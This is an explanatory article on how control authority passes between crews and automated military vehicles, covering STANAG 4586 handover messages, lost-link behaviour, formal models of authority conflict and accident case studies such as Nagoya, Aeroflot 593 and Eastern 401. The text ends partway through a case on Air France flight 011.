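# Ambiguous control authority in transfers between crews and autonomous military systems

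## Who holds control and how it changes hands

Control authority is the right and the technical ability to command a function of a system, such as steering, navigation or weapon release. Crews of military vehicles and weapons pass it to automation, other crews and other control stations, sometimes several times in one mission. During a transfer, there can be seconds or minutes when nobody holds control, two parties hold it, or someone is wrong about who holds it.

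In this invented example, a drone crew at a forward base is about to hand its aircraft to a crew at a rear station. The rear crew requests control. Its screen shows a road, and the camera turns when the operator moves the stick. The rear pilot radios, "We have it," and the forward pilot takes off the headset. But the software has given the rear crew control of only the camera, and the forward station still controls the flight path. Although no equipment has failed, the drone flies straight toward the edge of its cleared airspace for ninety seconds while both crews believe the rear station is flying it.

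### Authority over one function at a time

The two crews could make this mistake because "control of the drone" covers separate functions, and different parties can control the flight path, sensor and weapon at once. Authority is also relative. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines it as something one agent has over a resource with respect to another agent.

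NATO builds the separation into STANAG 4586, its standard for the interfaces between control stations and uncrewed aircraft. The technical content of the current edition, the fourth, is in NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), also known as AEP-84. NATO defines five levels of interoperability in a draft of the third edition, which is the source for the levels and messages described below. Details may differ in the fourth edition.

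| Level | What a control station can do at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive or pass on sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

A higher level does not include the levels below it. Control of a sensor at level 3 is independent of control of the aircraft at level 4, and a station that both flies the aircraft and points its camera exercises both. Level 3 is also divided by payload station, an individual mounting point on the aircraft. Since NATO counts weapons as payload, one crew could control the camera and another the weapon while a third flies the aircraft. Monitoring and control are also separate permissions. In the invented case, the rear crew held level 3 for the camera, and level 4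 had never been transferred.

### The parties to a transfer

A transfer of control is any change in who or what holds control authority over a function, planned or not. In a handoff the present holder offers control and the receiver accepts it. In a takeover the receiver seizes control without waiting for an offer. (NATO's own word, handover, covers the passing of an aircraft, a payload or a data link from one control station to another.)

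Control passes between person and machine whenever a pilot engages or disconnects an autopilot. It can also pass through a change of mode, the setting that determines what the automation controls and how it responds to inputs. People seldom steer highly automated vehicles. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO task group's report, Draper and van Breda describe the operator's role as overseeing programmed events and managing unexpected changes to the automated mission plan. This is supervisory control, in which the operator directs vehicles through goals and approvals instead of steering continuously. The machine may also take functions back, for example when a pilot's input would carry the aircraft outside its safe flight limits.

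A crew can become confused about who has control even when it moves only a metre or two between consoles in one room and the same people stay in charge of the same vehicle. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console was steering the ship.

In a transfer between crews, the losing crew gives up control of the vehicle and the gaining crew receives it. A launch team beside the runway may pass an aircraft to a mission crew on another continent. In a shift handover, one crew relieves another on a continuing task. This can happen without any technical transfer if the relief crew uses the same console, but the outgoing crew must still pass on situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

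A ground station can also pass control of a drone to a crewed aircraft. NATO allows the control station and its data link terminal to be on any platform, including another aircraft. The crew taking control must also attend to its own cockpit. Civil aviation also involves the company that supplies the radio link. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, treats a change of link provider in flight separately from a handover between pilot stations.

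### An orderly transfer, step by step

When control of a remotely piloted aircraft passes from one ground station to another under STANAG 4586, the stations exchange messages with a layer called the vehicle specific module. This module converts the common message format into the aircraft's own and may run on the ground or on board.

A transfer begins when the gaining station sends message 1, an authorisation request, which identifies the aircraft, the level, the payload station if there is one, and whether the crew wants to control or only monitor. One field marks the message as a request, a relinquishment, an override or a broadcast to discover what is available. A request is valid even if the crew selects level 3 when it needs level 4.

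The crews then match settings. Throttle position, commanded altitude and heading, autopilot mode, loaded route and lost-link plan should all agree before control moves, because any difference can take effect immediately. Near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, a Predator B's engine shut down because a lever on the gaining console was in the fuel cut-off position. Under STANAG 4586, the gaining station can query the module for the fields it supports, with their limits and default values, and it uses the defaults to set up its displays. The gaining crew still needs to check those values against the aircraft's actual state, which arrives in separate status messages. A careful crew can therefore take monitoring access first and watch for a while before asking for control.

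The losing station then releases control by sending message 1 marked as a relinquishment. NATO lets a station that controls the aircraft keep it until the station breaks the connection, relinquishes control, or is displaced by another station's override, which works only if the holder is not asserting override itself. Payload control is weaker, because a camera crew loses its camera as soon as the station flying the aircraft specifically requests it. This is pre-emption, which means taking a function from the agent controlling it without that agent's consent.

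If an aircraft has a single directional antenna, release also requires turning the antenna to the gaining station. Message 34000 supplies that station's position, the new radio frequencies and a time-out limit.

Acceptance has a technical part and a human part. The module answers the gaining station with message 2, which lists the access it has granted. If another station holds the function, the module must deny control unless the request is an override. This protects against two stations holding the function at once, but the function may still have no holder for a few seconds if the losing station relinquishes it before the gaining station's request has gone through, because NATO allows up to two seconds for the request and two for the response. For the human part, the gaining crew states that it now has control and what it controls.

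The transfer ends with confirmation. Message 35000 identifies the acquiring station and gives the status of the handover as not requested, in progress, successful or failed. NATO permits, but does not require, other stations on the network to monitor the module's responses to track who controls what. The surest check is to send a small command to each function that was supposed to transfer. In the invented case, the rear crew tested the camera but did not command a turn. A five-degree turn would have exposed the error while the forward pilot was still in the chair.

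STANAG 4586 does not cover how crews should speak to each other or how well trained they must be. NATO states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", and that levels 3 to 5 assume a concept of operations in which someone other than the aircraft's own unit operates it or its payload. The messages are still developing, and the U.S. Army has expanded its profiles based on the standard to include a more robust handover process for cases in which one party deals with many platforms at once.

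### Lost link: a transfer nobody requests

When a remote vehicle loses its data connection, known as lost link, control passes from the operator to onboard software, which follows a stored plan. Nobody requests the transfer at that moment, but the operator has agreed to it in advance by selecting what NATO calls rules of safety, such as a pre-programmed recovery route, during mission planning. These rules differ in how much priority they give to the emergency over the mission. Civil practice is similar. *RPAS Pilot-in-Command* quotes Eurocontrol specifications under which an aircraft that has lost its link entirely should revert to autonomous flight designed to keep other airspace users safe.

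When the link is lost, control passes to the onboard software with almost none of the steps of an orderly transfer. Nobody requests or releases control, the settings are whatever the planner stored, perhaps hours earlier, and any confirmation would have to travel over the lost link. The moment of transfer is also unclear, because the software can only infer a loss from silence, and designers set a time-out so that it doesn't react to every brief dropout. For a sense of scale, STANAG 4586 counts the time-out after which a data link switches to its fallback radio settings in steps of ten seconds. Until such a time-out expires, the crew may keep sending commands that never arrive while the aircraft continues on its last instruction.

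When the link returns, control transfers a second time, back to a crew that may find its aircraft on a different heading and in a different mode. If the link fails halfway through a handoff between crews, the stored plan may be one the losing crew loaded and the gaining crew has never seen.

### Four ways a transfer fails

Silent disengagement occurs when automation stops performing a function without a signal that the crew notices. Tessier and Dehais give the example of an autopilot that has disconnected without the crew realizing it, so nobody is flying the aircraft. A warning lamp or tone may well have worked, but the disengagement is still silent if nobody noticed it.

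The reverse problem is having too many controllers. In an authority conflict, two agents that can each command the same function pursue incompatible actions on it. The simplest form is a force fight, such as when a pilot and an autopilot command the same control surface in opposite directions. NATO's override rules determine which of two stations controls an aircraft, but not what happens when a person and the automation give conflicting commands within one station or cockpit.

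Responsibility for an engagement, the use of a weapon against a target, can be unclear even when every function has exactly one holder. One crew flies, another tracks the target, an officer elsewhere approves, and software may choose the moment of release. Each person may assume that the decision to fire belongs to someone else. A log of which station held the weapon function does not record who judged the target. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, which discusses AI agents more generally, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that connecting agents and tools does not by itself establish who is responsible for a subtask, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

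A transfer is badly timed when control reaches the right party too late to act, in the middle of a manoeuvre, or before that party understands the situation. Timing depends heavily on who may start the transfer. Tessier and Dehais note that if only the human can change the machine's level of autonomy, performance may suffer when the human reacts slowly or wrongly. If only the machine can change it, reactions may be faster, but the operator cannot step in on seeing the machine go wrong. Mirsky and colleagues add that the timing of a transfer has to allow for response delays and actions already underway.

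All four failures can happen when every component works, so testing each component alone can miss them. An engineer can show that an autopilot disconnects when it should and lights its lamp, that the lamp is legible, and that the crew can fly by hand, without testing whether a busy crew notices the lamp at the moment of disconnection. Testing two controllers separately cannot show whether they will oppose each other. Testing an approval screen with one operator cannot show whether an operator in a team would assume the decision belonged to a colleague, and testing a transfer with a receiver who is waiting for it reveals little about how one who is doing something else would respond. Designers often leave out the human side altogether, and Tessier and Dehais observe that much of the literature treats the operator as an infallible backup. Mirsky and colleagues call for evaluating the resulting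 system as a whole. For crews and automated vehicles, that means human-in-the-loop trials, which are simulated or live tests that measure how real operators perform with the system.

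## Formal models of authority and conflict

A formal model describes a system precisely enough for an analyst or a computer to work through its possible states. It can cover far more sequences of events than a trial with real operators, which can only sample the ways a crew and a machine might interact. However, it covers only the sequences that follow from what the modeller put in. The models below include the person as well as the machine.

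### Three grades of authority

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) divides the authority one agent has over a resource, relative to another agent, into three grades. An agent is a person or piece of software that can act on the vehicle. A resource is anything a plan depends on, such as a steering wheel, a battery's charge, a piece of information or a task.

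An agent has access if it can use a resource to reach a goal. It has pre-emptability if it can also take the resource from another agent whenever it needs to. It has a control guarantee if the other agent cannot take the resource away from it. One agent's control guarantee therefore rules out pre-emptability for the other. For example, an operator can be sure of keeping the steering only if the machine has no right to seize it. Each level of control is relative to a particular rival. A ground pilot may be able to pre-empt the autopilot but not the safety pilot, so designers of a system with three possible controllers have to settle three relationships for each resource.

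The table shows how the grades combine when an operator and a machine both try to control the steering. The top two rows also apply with the roles reversed, so that the machine is the stronger party.

| Operator | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptability | No access | The operator can take the steering at any time and cannot lose it |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The operator can take the steering at any time, and the machine must wait for its release |
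| Access | Access | Whoever has the steering keeps it until releasing it |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Either can take the steering at any time, and neither can be sure of keeping it |

The last combination is unstable because no rule stops the two parties from repeatedly taking control from each other. If the operator steers left around a rock while the machine steers right towards its next waypoint, each can keep taking the steering back until the vehicle hits the rock. Mercier and colleagues call this state "competition" and warn that it makes the system inefficient or even dangerous. They use "cooperation" for the state in which both parties have only access. In that state, a distracted operator or stalled software can keep the other party waiting indefinitely. NATO's standard avoids competition between two control stations by letting a station assert override, which in these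 terms gives it a control guarantee.

Mercier and colleagues built these relations into software that detects and resolves conflicts. In their example, a robot is driving to a waypoint when the operator unexpectedly takes the joystick. The steering now has two users but can serve only one at a time. The operator has pre-emptability and the robot has only access, so the operator's command takes precedence. The software then searches for a new plan that still serves both goals. If none exists, it may change the authority relation, and if that also fails, it drops a goal.

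Authority has to change when the operator drives too close to an obstacle. The software raises the robot to pre-emptability and then lowers the operator to access, so that the robot can steer away. This order passes through the competition state, which a designer would want to keep very brief. The operator also has to learn of the change, since people have kept steering a ground robot that was already returning to base with a failing battery.

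An earlier paper, *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008), sorts conflicts by which party disrupts whose plan. The parties can be the operator, the machine, the outside world and written procedures. A conflict can involve the operator alone, as when an operator gives two contradictory orders.

### Hidden transitions

Even when everyone's rights are clear, two agents can conflict because they have different information. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, distinguishes these "knowledge conflicts" from conflicts over a limited resource and conflicts between opposed goals. In one example, two agents both want an aircraft at 5,000 feet, but one believes it is at 6,000 feet and the other believes it is at 4,000, so one tries to descend while the other tries to climb.

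They use Petri nets to find such conflicts. A Petri net is a diagram made of places, which stand for conditions such as "autopilot on", and transitions, which stand for events. A token in a place means the condition holds. In the simplest nets, a transition can fire only when every place leading into it contains a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition leads to. A transition is dead if it can never fire again.

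In a model of a device that should go from state 1 to state 2, one token tracks what the machine has registered and another tracks what the operator knows. Both tokens start in state 1. If the operator and the machine make the change together, a single transition moves both tokens. A hidden transition is one that the machine can fire alone and that moves only the machine's token. After it fires, the machine is in state 2 but the operator's knowledge is still in state 1. The shared transition requires both tokens to be in state 1, so it is dead, meaning it can no longer fire. An analyst can search for dead transitions mechanically, whereas Pizziol and colleagues judge that listing every possible mismatch between two agents' knowledge would hardly be possible.

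One of their two real cases comes from civil aviation, where the record is unusually detailed. In this case, a mode change altered the effect of the next command, which could also happen in any military autopilot with similar modes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) gives the timeline. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height.

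As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched from a fixed rate of climb to a climb at constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began to level off for 5,000 feet and, as designed, disarmed the altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This would only have changed the rate of climb if the autopilot had not yet begun to level off, but it now cancelled the levelling-off, and no armed capture remained to start it again. The aircraft flew through 5,000 feet, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain pressed the altitude hold button.

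In the Petri net, reaching the target altitude switches the autopilot to altitude hold only if there is a token in "capture armed" or "levelling off". The autopilot had emptied one place and the captain the other, so the autopilot did not switch to altitude hold when the aircraft reached its altitude. The captain's explanation was wrong, since the capture had armed and then disarmed. The cue was a label disappearing from the display, and nobody could have read and acted on it in a tenth of a second.

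Their other case involved a helicopter drone called Ressac. In July 2011 Onera, the French aerospace research agency, was using it to test mission-planning software. The drone was to fly to waypoint alpha in phase 1, beta in phase 2 and gamma in phase 3. A pilot at the ground station and another in the field handled normal operations. A safety pilot could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, and could keep control for as long as necessary. In the terms above, the safety pilot had both pre-emptability and a control guarantee over the flight path. However, the Ressac software received no information about the switch's position.

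During phase 1 it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land the drone. On the way, the drone flew over waypoint alpha. The software was supposed to change phase only under autopilot, but its record still showed the autopilot flying, so it moved to phase 2. It also sent the message that would normally update the ground pilot's procedure, but the message was lost because that update worked only when the human side was in autopilot mode too.

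When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back. The operators expected the drone to resume its flight to alpha, but it headed for beta. They took this for a failure and began to panic. None of the dozen or so other team members involved in the test interpreted the drone's behaviour correctly either.

Authority over the flight path was correctly assigned throughout. The mismatch was in the mission phase, which nobody had thought of as something to be handed over. Any crew that returns a vehicle to automation therefore needs to agree on who is flying and also check what the software marked as complete while a person was flying.

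### Share the decision or inform the other agent

Pizziol and colleagues propose two remedies for a hidden transition. The designer can remove the machine's right to make the change alone, so that both agents take part in the decision. Ressac would then have started phase 2 only after the ground pilot agreed. Or the machine can keep that right and inform the other agent whenever it makes the change alone.

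In theory, either remedy brings the two tokens back together, but a human operator may miss or misread the message. Pizziol and colleagues represent this possibility with a "pseudo-firing", after which the operator's token is only possibly in the new state. The machine then has to estimate what the operator knows, for instance from the operator's later actions. Both of their cases support this caution, because the MD-88's display did change and the Ressac software did send a message.

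A shared decision is safer in this respect but not always possible. An autopilot that has reached its limits cannot wait for permission to disconnect, and after a lost link the system cannot reach the operator. An operator may also accept a change out of habit without reading it. The model would then record a shared decision even though the operator knew no more than before.

A simpler repair for Ressac would have been to inform the software instead of the pilot. A signal from the safety pilot's switch could have kept the mission in phase 1 during manual flight. Engineers can test whether the software receives a signal and how it responds, but they have no comparable test for whether a pilot landing a drone in the rain has taken in a line of text.

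### When a switch of control is worth its cost

Petri nets show whether a transfer can leave two agents unsynchronized, but they don't show whether the transfer was worth making. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) address this in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. Their method derives from models in which attackers and defenders seize a system from each other. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) adapted these models to a person and a machine that share a goal, and extended them to cases where their goals only partly agree.

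At each time step, each agent either stays idle or acts to change who has control. When the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both act. When the machine has control, it passes to the human with certainty if both act and with probability *p* if only the human acts. Each action carries a penalty, *h* for the human (such as the effort of switching attention) and *a* for the machine.

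Let *D* be the cost advantage of human control, meaning the expected future cost if the machine has control at the next step minus the expected future cost if the human does. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the options cost:

- one-sided override by the human: *h* − *pD*
- joint handoff to the human: *h* + *a* − *D*

A negative figure is a saving. The table uses invented switching costs of 2 for the human and 3 for the machine.

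| Cost advantage *D* | Override at *p* = 0.8 | Override at *p* = 0.3 | Joint handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +3 |
| 4 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +1 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| 20 | −14 | −4 | −15 |

At an override probability of 0.8, acting alone is better than doing nothing when *D* exceeds 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5, and better than a joint handoff when *D* is below 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15. Between those values, the human should take over alone. Above 15, a joint handoff is worth its extra cost of 3 because the machine's cooperation makes the transfer certain.

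The range for a one-sided override shrinks as *p* falls, and it vanishes at *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), which is 0.4 here. Below that probability, an override is never the cheapest choice. At 0.3 and an advantage of 10, it saves 1 while a joint handoff saves 5. The machine should then keep control until *D* reaches 5 and hand over jointly above that. (The conditions printed in Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem would start the handoff at about 4.3 when *p* is 0.3, but a comparison of the costs shows that this loses money, so to speak, until 5.)

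In the other direction, a human who has control should hand it to the machine only when machine control has an advantage of more than 5. With *p* at 0.8, whoever has control should therefore keep it anywhere between an advantage of 5 for the machine and an advantage of 2.5 for the human. This wide range discourages the rapid exchanges of control that characterize the competition state.

*Principled Authority Switching* defines *p* as the likelihood that the human exercises the right to override, and proposes estimating it by dividing observed overrides by the opportunities to override. The companion paper *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead defines *p* as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, given interface delays and the system's rules for resolving competing commands. The arithmetic is the same, but the remedies differ, since an alert may help an inattentive operator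 but does nothing for a slow interface. A low override count may also mean only that the machine was flying well and the human had no reason to intervene.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs of a quadrotor descending to a set altitude. Its average total cost was 40.5, which was 6 per cent lower than constant human control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than constant machine control (45.6). A rule that called in the human whenever the tracking error was large did worst, at 55.3, partly because it ignored the cost of switching. The "human" was a second control algorithm with a fixed schedule of override probabilities, so the result shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

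### One holder, known to both

The model's most important assumption here is that exactly one agent has control at every step and that both agents know which one. It represents control with a single variable, whose value is either human or machine. If control could instead lie with the human, the machine, both or neither, and the human's belief and the machine's record could each take the same four values, there would be 64 combinations. The model covers only the two in which all three values are human or all three are machine.

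Silent disengagement is among the other 62. If the autopilot has disengaged unnoticed, the human compares the cost of flying by hand with the cost of letting a working autopilot fly, finds little difference and does nothing, which is correct under the model's rules. The human should have compared flying by hand with leaving the aircraft with nobody flying it.

A failed override causes similar trouble. If an override has a 0.8 probability of success, one attempt in five leaves the machine in control. In the model, both agents know this at the next step and the human can try again. But a pilot who believes the attempt succeeded would not try again, and might start a manoeuvre that the machine opposes. Banik and Hovakimyan describe unequal information as a natural extension of *Flip-Team*. They also leave out how long a machine should wait for an operator to respond, which other models include.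 As it stands, the method suits systems in which the crew can already reliably see who has control.

### Searching every sequence of events

Analysts use model checking to search for the mismatches that the switching model leaves out. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, then do the same for the operator's mental model, which is what the operator expects the machine to do. They also specify a condition that should always hold between the two. A program then checks every reachable state and prints the events that led to any breach.

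Rushby applied this to the MD-88 case with a very small model. The machine had four climb and altitude modes and a capture that was either armed or not. The pilot expected the aircraft either to stop at the set altitude or not to stop there. This expectation matched the machine's state if the pilot expected a stop exactly when the capture was armed or the levelling-off had begun. In 0.24 seconds, the program found the sequence from the simulator, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the set altitude, and the pilot selects a vertical speed.

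Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft holds its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program detected a new error, in which pressing altitude hold during the climb would unexpectedly disarm the capture. After he corrected that, the program detected that a second press of the capture button during the levelling-off would lead the pilot to expect a continued climb, although the aircraft would still level off. The search ended without an error only after Rushby made the button inactive during that manoeuvre.

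Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's expectation flip at random moments. This produced many errors until Rushby added a light showing whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. However, the model treats the check and the action as one instant, so the analysis would miss a mode change between the two. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain's input.

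Rushby argues that a plausible expectation taken from training material is enough to model the pilot, because the aim is to find faults rather than prove their absence. This is a reply to the fair objection that nobody can read a pilot's mental model, let alone write it as a few rules. Rushby does not claim that the model matches the real autopilot, and states that the method leaves out overloaded attention and difficulty in recalling the right mental model. Pizziol and colleagues avoid the mental model by tracking only what the pilot has done and what the system has shown, though they assume that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic.

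Later work has extended the approach. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a civil driving system and found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed different behaviours, and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for showing the driver the system's state. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the exhaustive search with simulated pilots and automation to catch problems early in design. The modelling of people remains the weak point. According to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), most formal work on people and automation still relies on models of the person that are fixed or that describe how a person ought to behave.

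### Predicted conflicts in a flight simulator

Experiments can test whether a predicted conflict troubles real pilots. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot for a civil aircraft simulator, modelled it as a Petri net and found three hidden transitions that were certain to leave a dead transition. Ten general aviation pilots then flew a scenario containing all three hidden transitions. They had practised the situations beforehand and could recite the autopilot's logic, so ignorance of the system is a poor explanation for how they responded.

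In one situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off beneath another aircraft, but the autopilot was close to its speed limit and climbed instead. Nine pilots met this conflict and one resolved it. In another, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot, and the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm because the two could not sound together. All ten pilots noticed that something was wrong and seven resolved it. In the last, the autopilot levelled off when it should have descended. Eight of the nine pilots who met this conflict noticed it and one resolved it. The others who noticed attributed it to an autopilot failure.

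The Petri net had flagged all three as dead transitions and did not indicate that one would be so much easier to handle. Pizziol and colleagues attribute the difference partly to workload. The pilots were busy programming the autopilot during the initial climb, whereas at the disconnection they were already watching the altimeter as the aircraft neared its target altitude. The study used ten pilots and a fixed order of events, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

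Before anyone builds a simulator, analysts can use a formal model to find a sequence of events that puts a person and a machine in conflict, and to check whether a repair creates another. They cannot use it to estimate how often the sequence will occur in service or whether a busy crew will notice it in time. Pizziol and colleagues do not guarantee that their method finds every conflict. The results depend heavily on what the modeller includes in the system. A model built only from Ressac's software would have omitted the safety pilot's switch and therefore shown no conflict.

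## Accident reports: pilots and flight automation working against each other

Accident investigators can study only the sequence of events that happened, not every possible sequence as a model checker does. But a flight recorder lets them time those events to the second and plot the position of each control surface. Some of their most detailed reports concern force fights between a pilot and an autopilot or between two pilots.

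Engineers also use "force fight" to describe actuators pushing against each other on the same control surface. Large aircraft often have two or three actuators driving one surface, so that the surface still works if one fails. Small differences in adjustment cause the force fight, which wears out the structure, and designers deal with this by balancing the loads. Those actuators all follow the same command, whereas in the accidents described here the pilots and the automation gave conflicting commands.

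The most complete accident records are for civil aircraft, because civil authorities publish flight recorder data that armed forces often withhold. The same problems can arise in military aircraft, which also have autopilots that trim the aircraft and controls linked between two seats.

### Nagoya: pushing against the trim

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was descending to land at Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally tripped the go lever, a switch just below the thrust lever knob. The lever selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it, and the crew continued the landing. Thirteen seconds after the lever tripped, one of the pilots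 switched on both autopilots, which were in go-around mode.

| Local time | Event | Stabilizer | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer trips the go lever at about 1,070 feet | 5.3° nose-up | 0–1° nose-down |
| 20:14:18 | Autopilots come on at about 1,040 feet | 5.3° nose-up | 3.5° nose-down |
| about 20:14:36 | Stabilizer nears its limit at about 880 feet | 12.3° nose-up | 8.5° nose-down |
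| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust at about 570 feet | 12.3° nose-up | 9.9° nose-down |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over at about 510 feet | 12.3° nose-up | near the nose-down limit |

The control column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, which has about three times the elevators' area. If a pilot pushed the column hard enough, the autopilot's actuator disconnected from the elevators for as long as the push lasted, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. While the first officer pushed to get down to the runway, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer to climb. At first the two effects cancelled out and the aircraft flew level.

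In the terms of Mercier and colleagues, the pilot could pre-empt the elevators but not the stabilizer. Nothing in the cockpit warned of two opposing inputs. Trim wheels on the centre pedestal turned as the stabilizer moved, but they were not always in the pilots' field of view and the cockpit was dark. The aircraft had an audible warning of stabilizer movement, but it was silent whenever the autopilot was on. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in autopilot flight too, but removed that function altogether after the British regulator asked for the warning to sound less during automatic landings.

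The captain twice warned that go-around mode was still on and kept telling the first officer to push the column. Pressing the landing-mode button alone did not cancel go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or may have believed that a pilot could safely override them. The belief that overriding was safe had some basis, because the A300 allowed pilots to help the autopilot by pushing the column while the autopilot captured the glide path. The manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot and prohibited its use on a working one, but this guidance was little help to pilots who couldn't tell whether the autopilot was faulty.

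At 20:14:49 the first officer disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The pilots had regained control of the aircraft but did not know how it was trimmed. The stall protection then added thrust, which raised the nose further. After taking over, the captain first reduced thrust, apparently still hoping to land, then applied full thrust to go around. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed at about 20:15:45, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

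In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, Airbus aircraft had also gone badly out of trim after the crew and the autopilot opposed each other. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when its flight control computers next needed repair. None had gone for repair before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that the modification would have prevented the out-of-trim condition.

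### Losing part of the autopilot without noticing

An autopilot that disconnects when someone applies force to the controls creates a separate danger if it does so silently. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) describes how the relief captain of Aeroflot 593 let his 15-year-old son sit in the left seat while the airliner cruised over Siberia on 22 March 1994. The captain turned the aircraft with the autopilot's heading knob while the boy held the wheel. The captain then set the autopilot to return to its course, but someone kept one or both control wheels turned slightly to the right.

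Between 17:55:25 and 17:55:29, universal time, the combined force on the control wheels reached 11 to 13 kilograms. A clutch slipped, as designed, and disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, which control roll. No light or sound indicated the change, and the displays still showed the autopilot working in its selected mode. The autopilot was still holding altitude, but nobody was controlling the roll.

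The bank was 15 degrees at that moment and 20 degrees by 17:55:36, increasing too slowly for anyone to feel. The boy noticed first and asked, "Why is it turning?" The pilots decided the aircraft was entering a holding pattern. By 17:55:49 the bank had passed the 45-degree limit. To hold altitude in the steep bank, the autopilot increased the angle at which the wing met the air, and the aircraft began to shake as it neared a stall. The alarm for autopilot disconnection finally sounded at 17:56:11, when force on the column disconnected the altitude function as well. By then the aircraft was diving with its wings almost vertical. It hit the ground at 17:58:01, and all 75 people aboard died.

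The Russian Ministry of Transport concluded that the boy and the co-pilot of flight 593 were both holding their wheels, so the co-pilot could attribute the change in force to the boy when the clutch released. An experienced pilot holding the wheel alone would have felt the release. The clutch also released at a lower force than the 15 to 17 kilograms given in the manual. Flight 593 had the kind of override the crew at Nagoya had needed, one that would end the conflict with the automation, but its crew got no warning of the disengagement.

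On Eastern Air Lines flight 401, the automation disengaged silently, without a sustained struggle for control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) covers the flight's last minutes near Miami on 29 December 1972. The crew had abandoned a landing because a light did not confirm that the nose wheel was locked down. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot at 2,000 feet, and the crew turned their attention to the light.

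At 23:40:38 a half-second chime sounded because the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody commented on it or corrected the descent. About a minute later, an air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet, thought it might be a momentary radar error, and asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew replied that they would like to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people eventually died.

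FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, attributes the descent to an accidental autopilot disconnection that the crew missed. According to the aviation website Pilotfriend, 15 pounds of force on the column was enough to release altitude hold on the captain's autopilot computer, while the first officer's computer needed more than 20. A bump of 17 pounds could therefore have released altitude hold on the captain's side while the first officer's side still showed it as engaged. That would be another hidden transition, like the MD-88's disarmed altitude capture, and the crew's main cue would have been a brief chime.

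### Two pilots on linked controls

Pilots can also work against each other through the flight controls. *Dual inputs*, a review by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), describes three such cases in civil aircraft with linked control columns. Many military transports and training aircraft also have dual controls.

On 5 April 2022, Air France flight 011, a Boeing 777, was approaching Paris in cloud with the co-pilot flying by hand. The bank angle surprised the co-pilot, although BEA's *Other reports* gives the recorded bank as only about half a degree to the right. The co-pilot's inputs then rolled the aircraft left. At 6 degrees of left bank, the co-pilot began a go-around and pulled the nose up quickly. The captain, surprised by the movement, pushed the nose down.

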